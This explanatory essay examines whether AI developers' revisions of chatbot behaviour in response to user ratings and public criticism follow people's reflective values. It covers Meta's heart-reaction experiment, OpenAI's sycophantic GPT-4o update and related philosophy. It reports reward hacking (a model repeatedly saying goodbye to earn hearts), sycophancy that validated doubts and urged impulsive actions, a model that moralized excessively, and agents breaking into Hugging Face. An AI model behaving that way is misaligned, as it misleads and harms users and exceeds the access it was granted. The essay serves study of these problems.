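# Does revising AI behavior in response to public reaction follow people's considered values or their momentary preferences?

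## How public reaction changes an AI system after release

Reaction-driven revision is a change that a developer makes to a released AI system's behavior because of user ratings, usage data, complaints or public criticism. It is routine for chatbots, which run on large language models. These are programs that learn to continue text from very large collections of writing and are then trained further to act as assistants. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company, which makes ChatGPT, released five major updates to its model GPT-4o in the year after the model's launch in May 2024, all concerned with personality and helpfulness. Developers use the term iterative deployment for the wider practice of releasing successive versions to the public and correcting each based on how people use and receive it. This gives the public some influence over systems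 that hundreds of millions of people use, but it doesn't settle which reactions should count or whether the people reacting would stand by them later.

### From a base model to a chatbot

A language model starts as a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant with a recognizable manner. OpenAI describes two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI uses several sources of scores, called reward signals, which cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

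Training produces too many responses for people to rate by hand, so developers train a separate model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict human judgements. It usually learns from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. The model learns to assign scores r such that the probability of a person choosing response A over response B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards one as A's score increasingly exceeds B's. A reward model can also learn from single responses, by estimating how likely a user is to click a thumbs-up on each one.

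A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Developers can rewrite it without retraining the model, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it affects the model's output less than post-training does. Before releasing a new version to everyone, developers commonly run an A/B test, in which they randomly assign some users to the new version and others to the old one, then compare how the groups respond.

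Some developers also publish a behavior specification, a document that sets out how they intend their models to act. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification, the Model Spec, as a target usually up to three months ahead of the models' actual behavior. Someone who objects to a behavior can check the specification to see whether the developer intended it. OpenAI also revises the Model Spec in response to public feedback, so public reaction can change the specification as well as the model.

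### The revision loop

A developer releases a version, collects reactions, decides what they mean, trains or selects a new version on that basis, and releases it, which starts the cycle again. Any recorded reaction the developer uses this way is a feedback signal.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail an experiment in which Meta used user reactions to train its Meta AI chatbot. Users can press and hold a message to add a heart, but only about one message in a thousand receives one. The researchers collected a million responses from live traffic, oversampling those with hearts so that they made up a tenth of the set, and trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a response would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts (zero, 0.1 or 0.3),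 with the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Finally, they randomly assigned real users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the heavy one. Because only about one message in a thousand had received a heart, the larger increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Helpfulness scores from a separate reward model fell by about 4% and 16%, respectively. The tone grew more cheerful, and the heavily weighted version kept saying goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they end a chat, so saying goodbye had become a way to get hearts, and the model would do it turn after turn to someone typing gibberish. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. A company that looked only at hearts would have picked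 this version. The researchers caught the fault because they also read conversations and tracked helpfulness.

A developer can use public reaction to change a chatbot's responses without retraining it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a system designed to increase engagement. It drew several responses from an unchanged model, scored each with a reward model, and showed the user the one with the highest score. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model could help choose between finished versions of a chatbot. Across ten versions, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. A company could therefore reject a version before release if the reward model predicted that the public would like it less.

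### What the different channels record

A thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart can arrive within seconds of a response. It shows the developer that one person approved or disapproved of one message, but not why. Only a small share of users give this feedback. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) wonders who regularly presses thumbs-up, whereas a thumbs-down clearly comes from frustration. In Meta's data, people seldom rewarded a refusal, even when refusing was right, and the reward model trained on their heart reactions was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

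In a side-by-side choice, the user picks between two responses to the same prompt, which is nearly as fast as a click. Because the prompt is the same, the topic cannot explain the preference, but the user's reason still goes unrecorded. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), writing on OpenAI's alignment blog, paired contested prompts with written rubrics so that others could inspect why a crowd preferred one response, which a tally of choices does not show. Who chooses may also matter. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman's view that sycophancy, a system's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers.

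Usage data show how much people chat, whether they switch to another model and whether they come back, without asking anyone for a deliberate judgement. Han and colleagues counted newcomers as retained if they were still active 8 to 14 days after their first active day, so this signal takes a week or two to arrive, and the researchers warn that such long-term signals are harder to model. A ten-point rise in the rate of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These correlations do not show that training a chatbot to earn hearts would keep users for longer. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it tracks daily, weekly and monthly return because returning shows that the product is useful, but a person may also return out of habit or loneliness.

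In a complaint, users can give reasons and describe a fault that no one had thought to measure. Complaints can reach the head of a company within hours, but they overrepresent people who like to post. Some of the most revealing messages do not look like complaints. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that in March 2025 OpenAI's leaders received a run of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company's strategy chief said that these emails first drew its attention to the new behavior.

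Journalists can alert people who never use the product to a problem, typically within days. Lawsuits and political pressure take months or years, but they concern harms that no rating would capture. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he took his life in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that at least 13 lawsuits allege harm from GPT-4o. Such pressure can lead a company to act regardless of what most of its users want.

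### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing another update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update included better use of memory from earlier conversations, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Lambert infers, from outside OpenAI, that the company had trained a reward model to predict those clicks.

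Engineers produced many candidate versions. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one version, which the company came to call HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, also generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it.

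The model also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk with a model and judge how it behaves. Some of them said this one felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the Times reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had favorable numbers and an unease it could not quantify, and it launched the model. It later said it did so because the users who had tried the model liked it.

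The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first replied publicly that Friday, when he agreed with a user on X who had called the model a yes-man and said he would fix it. Dozens of people shared examples on Reddit. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later described more serious behavior, saying the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

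Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, compared leaked copies of the old and new text. OpenAI had removed an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and told the model to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later said the old wording had not caused the fault. On Monday 28 April, the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

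In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, dated 29 April 2025, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, which was more careful about causes, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favor agreeable responses and had likely amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. It described the launch as "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases over behavioral problems even when A/B tests looked good, test for sycophancy before deployment, and announce subtle updates as well as large ones.

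Some well-respected people in the field suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and retreated only because of the reaction. Lambert rejected this. He judged the flattery a training and evaluation error, and reported that the people who train model behavior at the leading laboratories were not thinking about retention at all. The Times reporting complicates his defense but does not refute it. By then, the product team considered the rate at which users returned an important measure, so retention could influence which version OpenAI released even if the people training the versions never thought about it.

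### Ratings against criticism

The case offers evidence both for and against revising AI behavior in response to public reaction. Users' ratings helped create the fault, and their favorable response in A/B tests helped get it released despite staff doubts. Public criticism then exposed the fault within three days, faster than any internal process had, and led to the rollback.

The criticism came from OpenAI's most vocal users, however, and the people in the A/B test, who liked the model, may have been closer to the average user. Lambert raises the possibility that the update was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. The best reasons for withdrawing it were a standard that OpenAI had already written down and the danger to people who relied on the chatbot for personal advice, and neither depends on how many users complained. The rollback also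 left part of the problem in place. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates had also covered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept this version because going back further would have meant giving up gains in math, science and coding.

OpenAI's later releases responded to opposing complaints. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI used sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was less prevalent than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Some users found the new model cold, and protests led OpenAI to delay retiring GPT-4o, which it later scheduled for February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). With GPT-5.1, OpenAI made its most-used model "warmer by default" after hearing from users that AI should be enjoyable to talk to. GPT-5.3 Instant, released in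 March 2026, refused and moralized less because users had told OpenAI that the previous version could be preachy.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, Fidji Simo, then its head of applications, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that a developer has to balance what people say they want in the moment with what they actually want from AI over time. A momentary preference is what a person favors during an interaction or soon after, before experiencing its consequences or thinking further. A reflective value is what that person would endorse with time, relevant information and awareness of what shaped the judgement. A thumbs-up or an angry post can express either. The question is whether revising an AI system in response to public reaction follows people's reflective values or their momentary preferences, and how a developer could tell the difference before acting on a reaction.

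## What makes a preference reflective, and what it means to track one

A person can want something and wish she did not, or want it tonight and regret it next week. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to decide which of her conflicting preferences others should treat as hers. Some depend on how her desires fit together, and others on what she knows or the conditions in which she judges.

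### Accounts of reflective preference

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that to be a person is to care which of one's desires one acts on. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a wish that a certain desire be one's will, meaning the desire that actually produces action. A second-order desire need not be a volition. *Frankfurt's Theory* retells Frankfurt's example of a psychologist who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug.

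Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug while wishing that his desire to abstain would win. A user who returns to a chatbot every night for praise, and wishes that praise did not bring her back, is in a similar position. Her visits show which desire won, even though she wanted the other to win. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires, is only another desire and has no special authority just because it is second-order. The user might have formed her wish in a moment of embarrassment, or because she believed something false about the chatbot.

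Informed-preference accounts deal with false beliefs directly. In 1979 Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive or arise from "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant available information to mind. The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Peter Railton added a step in 1986, in which a fully informed version of the person, free of errors in reasoning, considers her actual situation and decides what she would want her actual self to want. The step matters because the two selves have different needs. A novelist who already knew every flaw in her manuscript would have no use for criticism, but she would want her uninformed self to seek it. *Full-Information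 Theories of Individual Good* (1995) attributes the appeal of these accounts to the ideas that a person's good should depend on something in her own motivation and that better information improves her judgement of it.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls started from moral judgements that people actually make and set aside those made hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when the person stood to gain from the answer. He called the rest considered judgements. A person then looks for principles that would account for these judgements and revises either the principles or the judgements where they clash until the two fit, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. His criteria for considered judgements don't require a perfectly informed observer, so a researcher can partly apply them to real people.

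Economists draw a similar distinction when they study data on choices. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) define revealed preferences as the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions, and normative preferences as those that represent the person's actual interests. At four companies, 25% to 43% of new employees had joined the retirement savings plan after six months when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the employer enrolled them automatically. The employees' interests are unlikely to have differed as much as their enrollment did. Beshears and colleagues list five conditions that widen the gap between what people choose and what serves them: passive acceptance of a default, complexity, little personal experience, marketing, and consequences spread over time.

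Beshears and colleagues illustrate the effect of time with a small calculation. An action lowers a person's satisfaction by 4 units when she does it and raises it by 6 units one period later. She discounts anything in the future by half, whether it is one period away or ten. In advance, the action is worth −(½ × 4) + (½ × 6) = 1, so she plans to do it. When the time comes, the loss is immediate and no longer discounted, so the value becomes −4 + (½ × 6) = −1, and she declines. Frank criticism from a chatbot can follow the same pattern, since it stings at once and helps later. The same user could ask for it in her settings for next month and give it a thumbs-down tonight. The calculation does not show which choice reflects her interests, and Beshears and colleagues say that deciding this requires a further normative assumption.

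The definition of a reflective value combines parts of these accounts. It lists awareness of influence separately from information because a user could know every fact about an answer without knowing that the developer had trained the system to win her approval.

### Individual values, shared norms and wellbeing

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system might do for a person: what she instructs, what she intends, what her behavior reveals she prefers, what she would want if she were rational and informed, what is objectively in her interest, and what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Each one after the first addresses a problem with the one before it. Following instructions literally can go wrong, as it did for King Midas, so intentions seem a better target, but people can intend foolish or harmful things.

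Clicks and return visits fall under revealed preferences. Gabriel objects that people prefer things that harm them, whether from ignorance, addiction or impatience; that some of their preferences are about how others should live; and that people with few opportunities learn to want less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough to align AI with human values. Reflective values come closest to the fourth item, informed preferences. Gabriel objects to these because someone who is informed and reasons well could still have almost any goal, including a cruel one.

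A considered norm is a shared standard of conduct that people uphold after reflection and can defend with reasons. It is closest to the last item, values as a society defines them. Such a norm can conflict with the reflective values of every individual user. For example, someone in a dispute with a neighbor might, after full reflection, want her assistant to mislead the neighbor. She might also support a rule against assistants misleading people, because her neighbor's assistant could otherwise mislead her. Adding up what each user wants from her own assistant would miss that rule.

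Wellbeing is also distinct from reflective preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, report the philosopher Daniel Hausman's view that satisfying someone's preferences does not constitute her wellbeing, even if the preferences are rational and informed. Preferences are usually good evidence of wellbeing, because people consider their own welfare when they choose, but people sometimes knowingly choose against their own interests. A writer might reflectively prefer honest reviews that leave her less happy, and a developer who measured only her mood would conclude that the honest reviews had failed her.

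*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes Gabriel's last category, values, as vaguely defined and hard to apply. It proposes to define values as criteria that people use in choosing and do not treat merely as means to something else. With that definition, a researcher can ask a user to describe a choice she made according to her values and study what part they played. A developer learns more from "I chose the blunter answer because I want to know the truth" than from the choice alone.

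### Tracking and mere agreement

Suppose a developer must choose between versions A and B of a system. Let R be the version that public reactions favor and V the version that people would choose on reflection. Reactions agree with reflection when R = V. They track reflection when two things hold:

1. R = V.
2. If V had been the other version, R would have been the other version too.

The second condition resembles one that the philosopher Robert Nozick placed on knowledge in 1981. He argued that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. A stopped clock fails a similar condition even when it shows the right time, because it would show the same time at any other hour.

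An invented example shows how far agreement and tracking can diverge. A developer compares 100 pairs of AI versions, with one warmer and one plainer version in each pair. On reflection, users would choose the warmer version in 90 pairs and the plainer one in 10. The developer has two feedback signals, a thumbs-up rate and a survey that users answer a week later.

| Signal | Favors the warmer version where V is warmer (90 pairs) | Favors the warmer version where V is plainer (10 pairs) | Agreement with V |
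|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up rate | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Survey after a week | 72 | 2 | 80% |

The thumbs-up rate is right more often than the survey, but it favors the warmer version every time, whatever people would choose on reflection. One way to measure a signal's sensitivity is to take the share it gets right of the pairs where people would choose the warmer version on reflection, then subtract the share it gets wrong of the pairs where they wouldn't. This gives 90/90 − 10/10 = 0 for the thumbs-up rate and 72/90 − 2/10 = 0.6 for the survey.

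The difference becomes a problem as the developer keeps revising. After many updates that add warmth, the system may already be about as warm as people would want, so that on reflection they prefer the warmer version in only 30 of the next 100 pairs. If both signals behave as before, the thumbs-up rate now matches people's reflective preferences in 30% of pairs, while the survey still matches them in 80%. Thumbs-up worked well for the developer earlier because more warmth was nearly always an improvement then.

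A high sensitivity score is evidence of tracking but cannot prove it. Suppose the more accurate version in each pair was also shorter, and users clicked thumbs-up because they like short answers. The score would be high even though accuracy had no influence on the clicks. To check for this, the developer could build two versions with the same length and tone and add errors to one, choosing errors that users would mind if they knew about them. If both versions get the same ratings, the ratings do not track reflective values about accuracy. Meta's experiment with heart reactions gives some reason to expect the ratings to be the same, since the reward model trained on hearts was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

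R can also stand for the outcome of a whole revision process, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update. If most users would have rejected the update on reflection, the withdrawal agreed with their reflective values. Whether it tracked those values depends on whether OpenAI would have kept the update if most users had welcomed it on reflection. If the same vocal minority would have protested just as loudly and OpenAI would still have withdrawn the update, then the withdrawal agreed with users' reflective values partly by luck.

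For a single user, V is one person's choice. For a population, someone has to decide how to combine many people's choices, for instance by majority or by giving extra weight to users at risk of serious harm, and different rules can produce different Vs. A signal can therefore track the majority's reflective choice but not that of a vulnerable minority.

### Flattery disowned and flattery endorsed

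Suppose a user shows a chatbot her business plan, enjoys its praise and clicks thumbs-up. A week later, after an accountant shows her the flaws in the plan, she wishes the chatbot had been frank. The click recorded a momentary preference. Her later judgement is more plausibly reflective because she has learned something relevant. A week's delay alone would not make it reflective. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch. Letting current hunger affect a choice for next week seems irrational, but that doesn't show that the healthy snack is the more rational choice. Similarly, if the user rejected the praise because she was in a bad mood, her later judgement would be another momentary preference.

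A second user learns the same facts about her own plan. She also learns that training chatbots on approval can make them flattering, and she sees how the praise has harmed her. She still wants it, because encouragement keeps her working and she gets her criticism elsewhere. Her thumbs-up expresses a reflective value, and a revision that removes the praise goes against that value, even if the revision suits most people. Her preference is also reflective on Frankfurt's account, because she endorses the desire that moves her.

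Her case is less secure if the chatbot helped form the standard she now judges it by. Months of praise could have taught her to expect little else from a reader, much as Gabriel's deprived person learns to expect little from life. If she reflects on that influence and still approves, her preference counts as reflective under the definition, because she must know what shaped her judgement but the influence need not have been good. A critic can still argue that flattery harms her wellbeing or violates a shared norm of honesty, but those arguments need their own evidence.

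### Huckleberry Finn

When an impulse and a considered principle conflict, the principle is not always the better guide. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim, who is escaping slavery, travel down the Mississippi. Huck believes, as his society taught him, that he is helping to steal Jim from his owner. After thinking it over, he sets out to turn Jim in, but when two men hunting for runaways question him, he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he reproaches himself for weakness.

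Jonathan Bennett used Huck Finn's story in 1974 to argue that sympathy can correct a bad morality that a person sincerely holds. He thought principles can also correct sympathy, so he did not conclude that people should always follow their feelings. Nomy Arpaly went further in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). On her reading, Huck acts as he does because he has come to see Jim as a fellow human being during their journey, although he could not offer this as a reason. She takes his impulse to respond to the morally important fact, which his deliberation leaves out.

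If a reflective value were whatever a person concludes after thinking, a system that tracked Huck's values would hand Jim over. One reply is that Huck's reflection was incomplete because he did not realize that a slaveholding society had shaped his conscience. Had he known, he might have sided with his sympathy. This reply probably works for Huck, but an educated slaveholder could have known where his opinions came from and kept them. Reflective values can therefore be wrong, and a revision process could track them perfectly and still produce a system that acts badly.

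The example also suggests that a quick reaction is not necessarily a flawed one. A user who immediately recoils from a cruel answer may have noticed something her stated principles omit. Her reaction is momentary, but it can express a value she would later endorse.

### Whether there is an answer to find

Full-information accounts appeal to what a person would want if she knew what each of her possible lives was like. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that she could not compare the lives in this way. If she samples them in sequence, her memories of the early ones change how the later ones feel, and no one who remembers many lives can experience what it is like to have known only one. Even if her memory is erased between samples and restored at the end, she may have no stable way to compare the experiences. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information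 Accounts of the Good*, raises a related problem about choices such as whether to live a secular or a religious life. Each life would make the chooser a different person, with different loves and hates, and it is unclear which person's reactions should decide.

Rosati also doubts that the fully informed self has authority over the actual one. Norlin (1995) summarizes one of Rosati's premises as saying that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and an advisor who knows everything may have come to care about other things. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's motivations already include her ideals about what kind of person to be, so an account built on those motivations can take such ideals into consideration. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, instead holds that the advisor could reasonably want for the actual person only what it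 could give her reliable grounds to want.

Sobel and Rosati criticize idealization that requires a person to compare whole lives. Most AI revisions need much less idealization, such as asking whether a user would still prefer a flattering review after a week, with the review's errors marked. The objection still applies to revisions to companion chatbots, because someone who spends years with one may come to value different things than she otherwise would have.

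Infante and colleagues criticize, on different grounds, economists who try to recover people's true preferences by removing the effects of psychological errors. They call this method preference purification and argue that it assumes each person has a perfectly rational inner agent whose choices are distorted by human psychology. No psychological theory explains how such an agent would form its preferences. They illustrate the problem with Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who is Joe with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows everything about how cake affects health and pleasure. But if Joe's values do not determine how to weigh health against pleasure, SuperReasoner has no reason to resist the display's influence and may also choose whichever item is more prominent.

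A defender of reflective values doesn't need to assume an inner agent. If someone cares about her health but binges on sugar and regrets it each time, her concern and regret are part of her ordinary psychology, and together they support the claim that she would rather not binge. Reflective values in this sense are dispositions, like the tendency of salt to dissolve in water. The claim that a user would reject flattery after seeing its errors is a prediction about how she would respond in other conditions, and it can be true even if she has no complete ranking of her preferences stored in her head.

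Such a prediction may still have no single answer, as an episode from decision theory suggests. In one choice, a person can take $500,000 for certain or accept a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In another, she chooses between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many people take the certain sum in the first case and the chance of the larger prize in the second. Expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability, rules out this combination because the two cases differ only in what both options pay in 89% of outcomes. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had set out the theory's axioms, made the same choices himself. He then redescribed the gambles as a draw from 100 lottery tickets, changed his second choice and said that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues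 answer that nothing shows his sequence of reflections to be the only correct one. Another person might have thought just as carefully and changed the first choice instead.

What people prefer on reflection can also depend on how they reflect. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several methods philosophers have proposed, including having full information, vividly imagining the facts, removing biases, and reaching the end of a long process of argument. The same user could choose a gentle chatbot after vividly imagining a lonely evening and a blunt one after a long argument about honesty.

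The best response is to leave V undefined in such cases. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for the same energy because the tariffs are confusing. Similarly, almost any method of reflection would lead a patient to reject a wrong drug dose that a chatbot states in a pleasant tone. But reflection may not settle whether a greeting should be slightly warmer or slightly cooler. There is then no reflective choice for reactions to track, and the developer needs another way to decide, such as letting each user pick.

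### Signs of a reflective preference

No one can observe V directly, so a researcher has to look for likely features of a reflective preference, such as lasting as people gain experience. Beshears and colleagues report that new credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and they treat the later behavior as the better guide to what people want. For a chatbot, this suggests giving more weight to the judgements of people who have lived with the consequences of its answers. But long use can also create habit and attachment, so a lasting preference is stronger evidence when the person has spent time away from the system or with an alternative.

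A reflective preference should also persist after a person learns relevant information. To test this, a researcher can show users the errors in an answer they liked, or tell them how the developer trained the system, and ask again. A brief notice is a weak test because people who keep their preference after reading it may not have absorbed the information. Beshears and colleagues describe a two-page survey that explained to employees how to benefit from their employer's matching contributions. Those outside the savings plan still did not join afterward.

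A reflective preference should depend little on irrelevant details. If users change their choice when the developer swaps the order of two responses or makes the other version the default, their original choice is poor evidence of what they would stand by. Beshears and colleagues recommend active decisions, in which people must choose and no option is preselected. Rawls's conditions also require the person to be calm and have nothing to gain from her answer. Confidence is slight evidence of a reflective preference too, since investors who chose low-fee index funds were more confident in their choice than those who chose expensive ones.

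What people say about their own behavior can reveal a conflict that does not show up in usage data. Beshears and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit. This does not settle what smokers value, since saying so takes no effort and may be a way to seek approval, but a researcher who looked only at cigarette sales would not know there was a question. The reasons people give are useful in a similar way, because others can check whether they rest on false beliefs. However, Huck's case shows that a person can respond to a good reason he is unable to state.

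Each of these signs can mislead, so Beshears and colleagues want governments to advise people only where several measures of their interests agree, and to stay out where the measures conflict. A developer can't stay out as easily, because keeping the current version is also a choice. Where users' later judgments, informed choices and stated aims all favor one version, the developer has good evidence of V and can test whether clicks and complaints would have led to the same version.

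## The argument that society discovers its norms by reacting to released systems

Developers defend iterative deployment partly by arguing that no one can work out in advance how an AI system should treat people. The public has to find out by living with released systems and objecting to what goes wrong, and reaction-driven revision turns the objections into better behavior. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

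1. For new kinds of AI behavior, no settled norm exists in advance.
2. People cannot judge such behavior well until they live with it.
3. Their reactions carry information about what they would endorse on reflection.
4. Developers can find and reverse mistakes at a tolerable cost.
5. Repeated correction therefore brings AI behavior closer to norms that people endorse.

The fifth claim could be false even if the first four are true, because a series of well-informed corrections can still settle on the wrong norm or swing back and forth.

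### How OpenAI has stated it

OpenAI traces iterative deployment to GPT-2, a language model it announced in 2019 but at first withheld for fear of misuse. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls that fear misplaced but says it led the company to discover the strategy. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy lead who took part in decisions about the release, disputes this history. He wrote on X that OpenAI released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, so the cautious release was already iterative deployment (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, the GPT-2 episode gives no reason to think that learning from use can replace caution before release.

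OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, contains most of the argument. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition would let people "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low". It added that planning without experience was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It wanted the public to use weaker systems first so that no one would have only one chance to get a powerful system right. It also said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

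In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* tied the argument to the view that AI improves continuously. If AGI arrived in one sudden jump, developers could only practice for it by treating weaker systems with outsized caution. If AI improves continuously, developers can learn about each system from the one before it, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI conceded that lessons from one model might not hold for later ones, and that it might release some future systems only to trusted users. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects that AI has already changed abruptly and will do so again. An abrupt change would weaken both the second and fourth premises, since people would have had no practice with the new behavior and mistakes could do more harm.

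OpenAI's wording became more guarded in 2026. In April, Altman wrote that society and technology "co-evolve", that this takes time, and that iterative deployment is not the company's only safety strategy. In July, OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman then said that developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden" against new capabilities, according to Samaa TV's *Sam Altman says AI progress may need to slow for public safety*. He still defended iterative deployment at the New York Times's DealBook Summit in November. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's coverage, he said that facing reality is the only way OpenAI knows to make the technology safe.

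On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company also proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This reverses the order of the 2023 argument for the most capable systems, because the evidence of safety has to come first.

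### Older versions of the argument

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem that iterative deployment tries to solve, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not know how it will affect society. By the time they know, society may depend on it so heavily that it is very hard to change.

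Society can try to predict a new technology's effects earlier, or it can introduce the technology gradually, monitor what happens and improve it along the way. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, prefers gradual introduction because prediction always leaves surprises and can draw attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios, such as tiny self-copying robots that consume all matter on the planet. He calls a technology experimental when people have little experience of operating it. Introducing such a technology is a social experiment, even if nobody designed it as one.

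Van de Poel traces this approach to several earlier thinkers. The philosopher Karl Popper favored small social experiments in limited parts of society over revolutionary change. The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought planners know too little to plan comprehensively and do better to take small steps and learn from their errors. The American pragmatist John Dewey applied the idea to ethics, treating moral principles as hypotheses for people to test in new situations.

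However, Dewey did not regard every reaction as a test result. In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), he distinguished what is satisfying from what is satisfactory. Someone who says a meal satisfies her is reporting an experience. If she calls it satisfactory, she is judging that it will do, given where it came from and what will follow from eating it, and she may have to investigate first. By this standard, an inquiry into a chatbot's behavior can use a thumbs-up as material but not as its conclusion.

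John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to try different "experiments of living", so long as they do not injure others, because experience shows what each way of living is worth. In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, Anderson (1991) uses Mill's own life as her main example of how such an experiment could test a view about what is good. Mill's father raised him on the philosophy of Jeremy Bentham, who measured the good by the quantity of pleasure. At twenty, Mill realized that achieving all his aims for society would not make him happy, and he fell into a long depression. He recovered partly by reading poetry and came to believe that some pleasures are better in kind than others. On Anderson's reading, the crisis counted against Bentham's view, and Mill's later view gained support because it made better sense of his experience.

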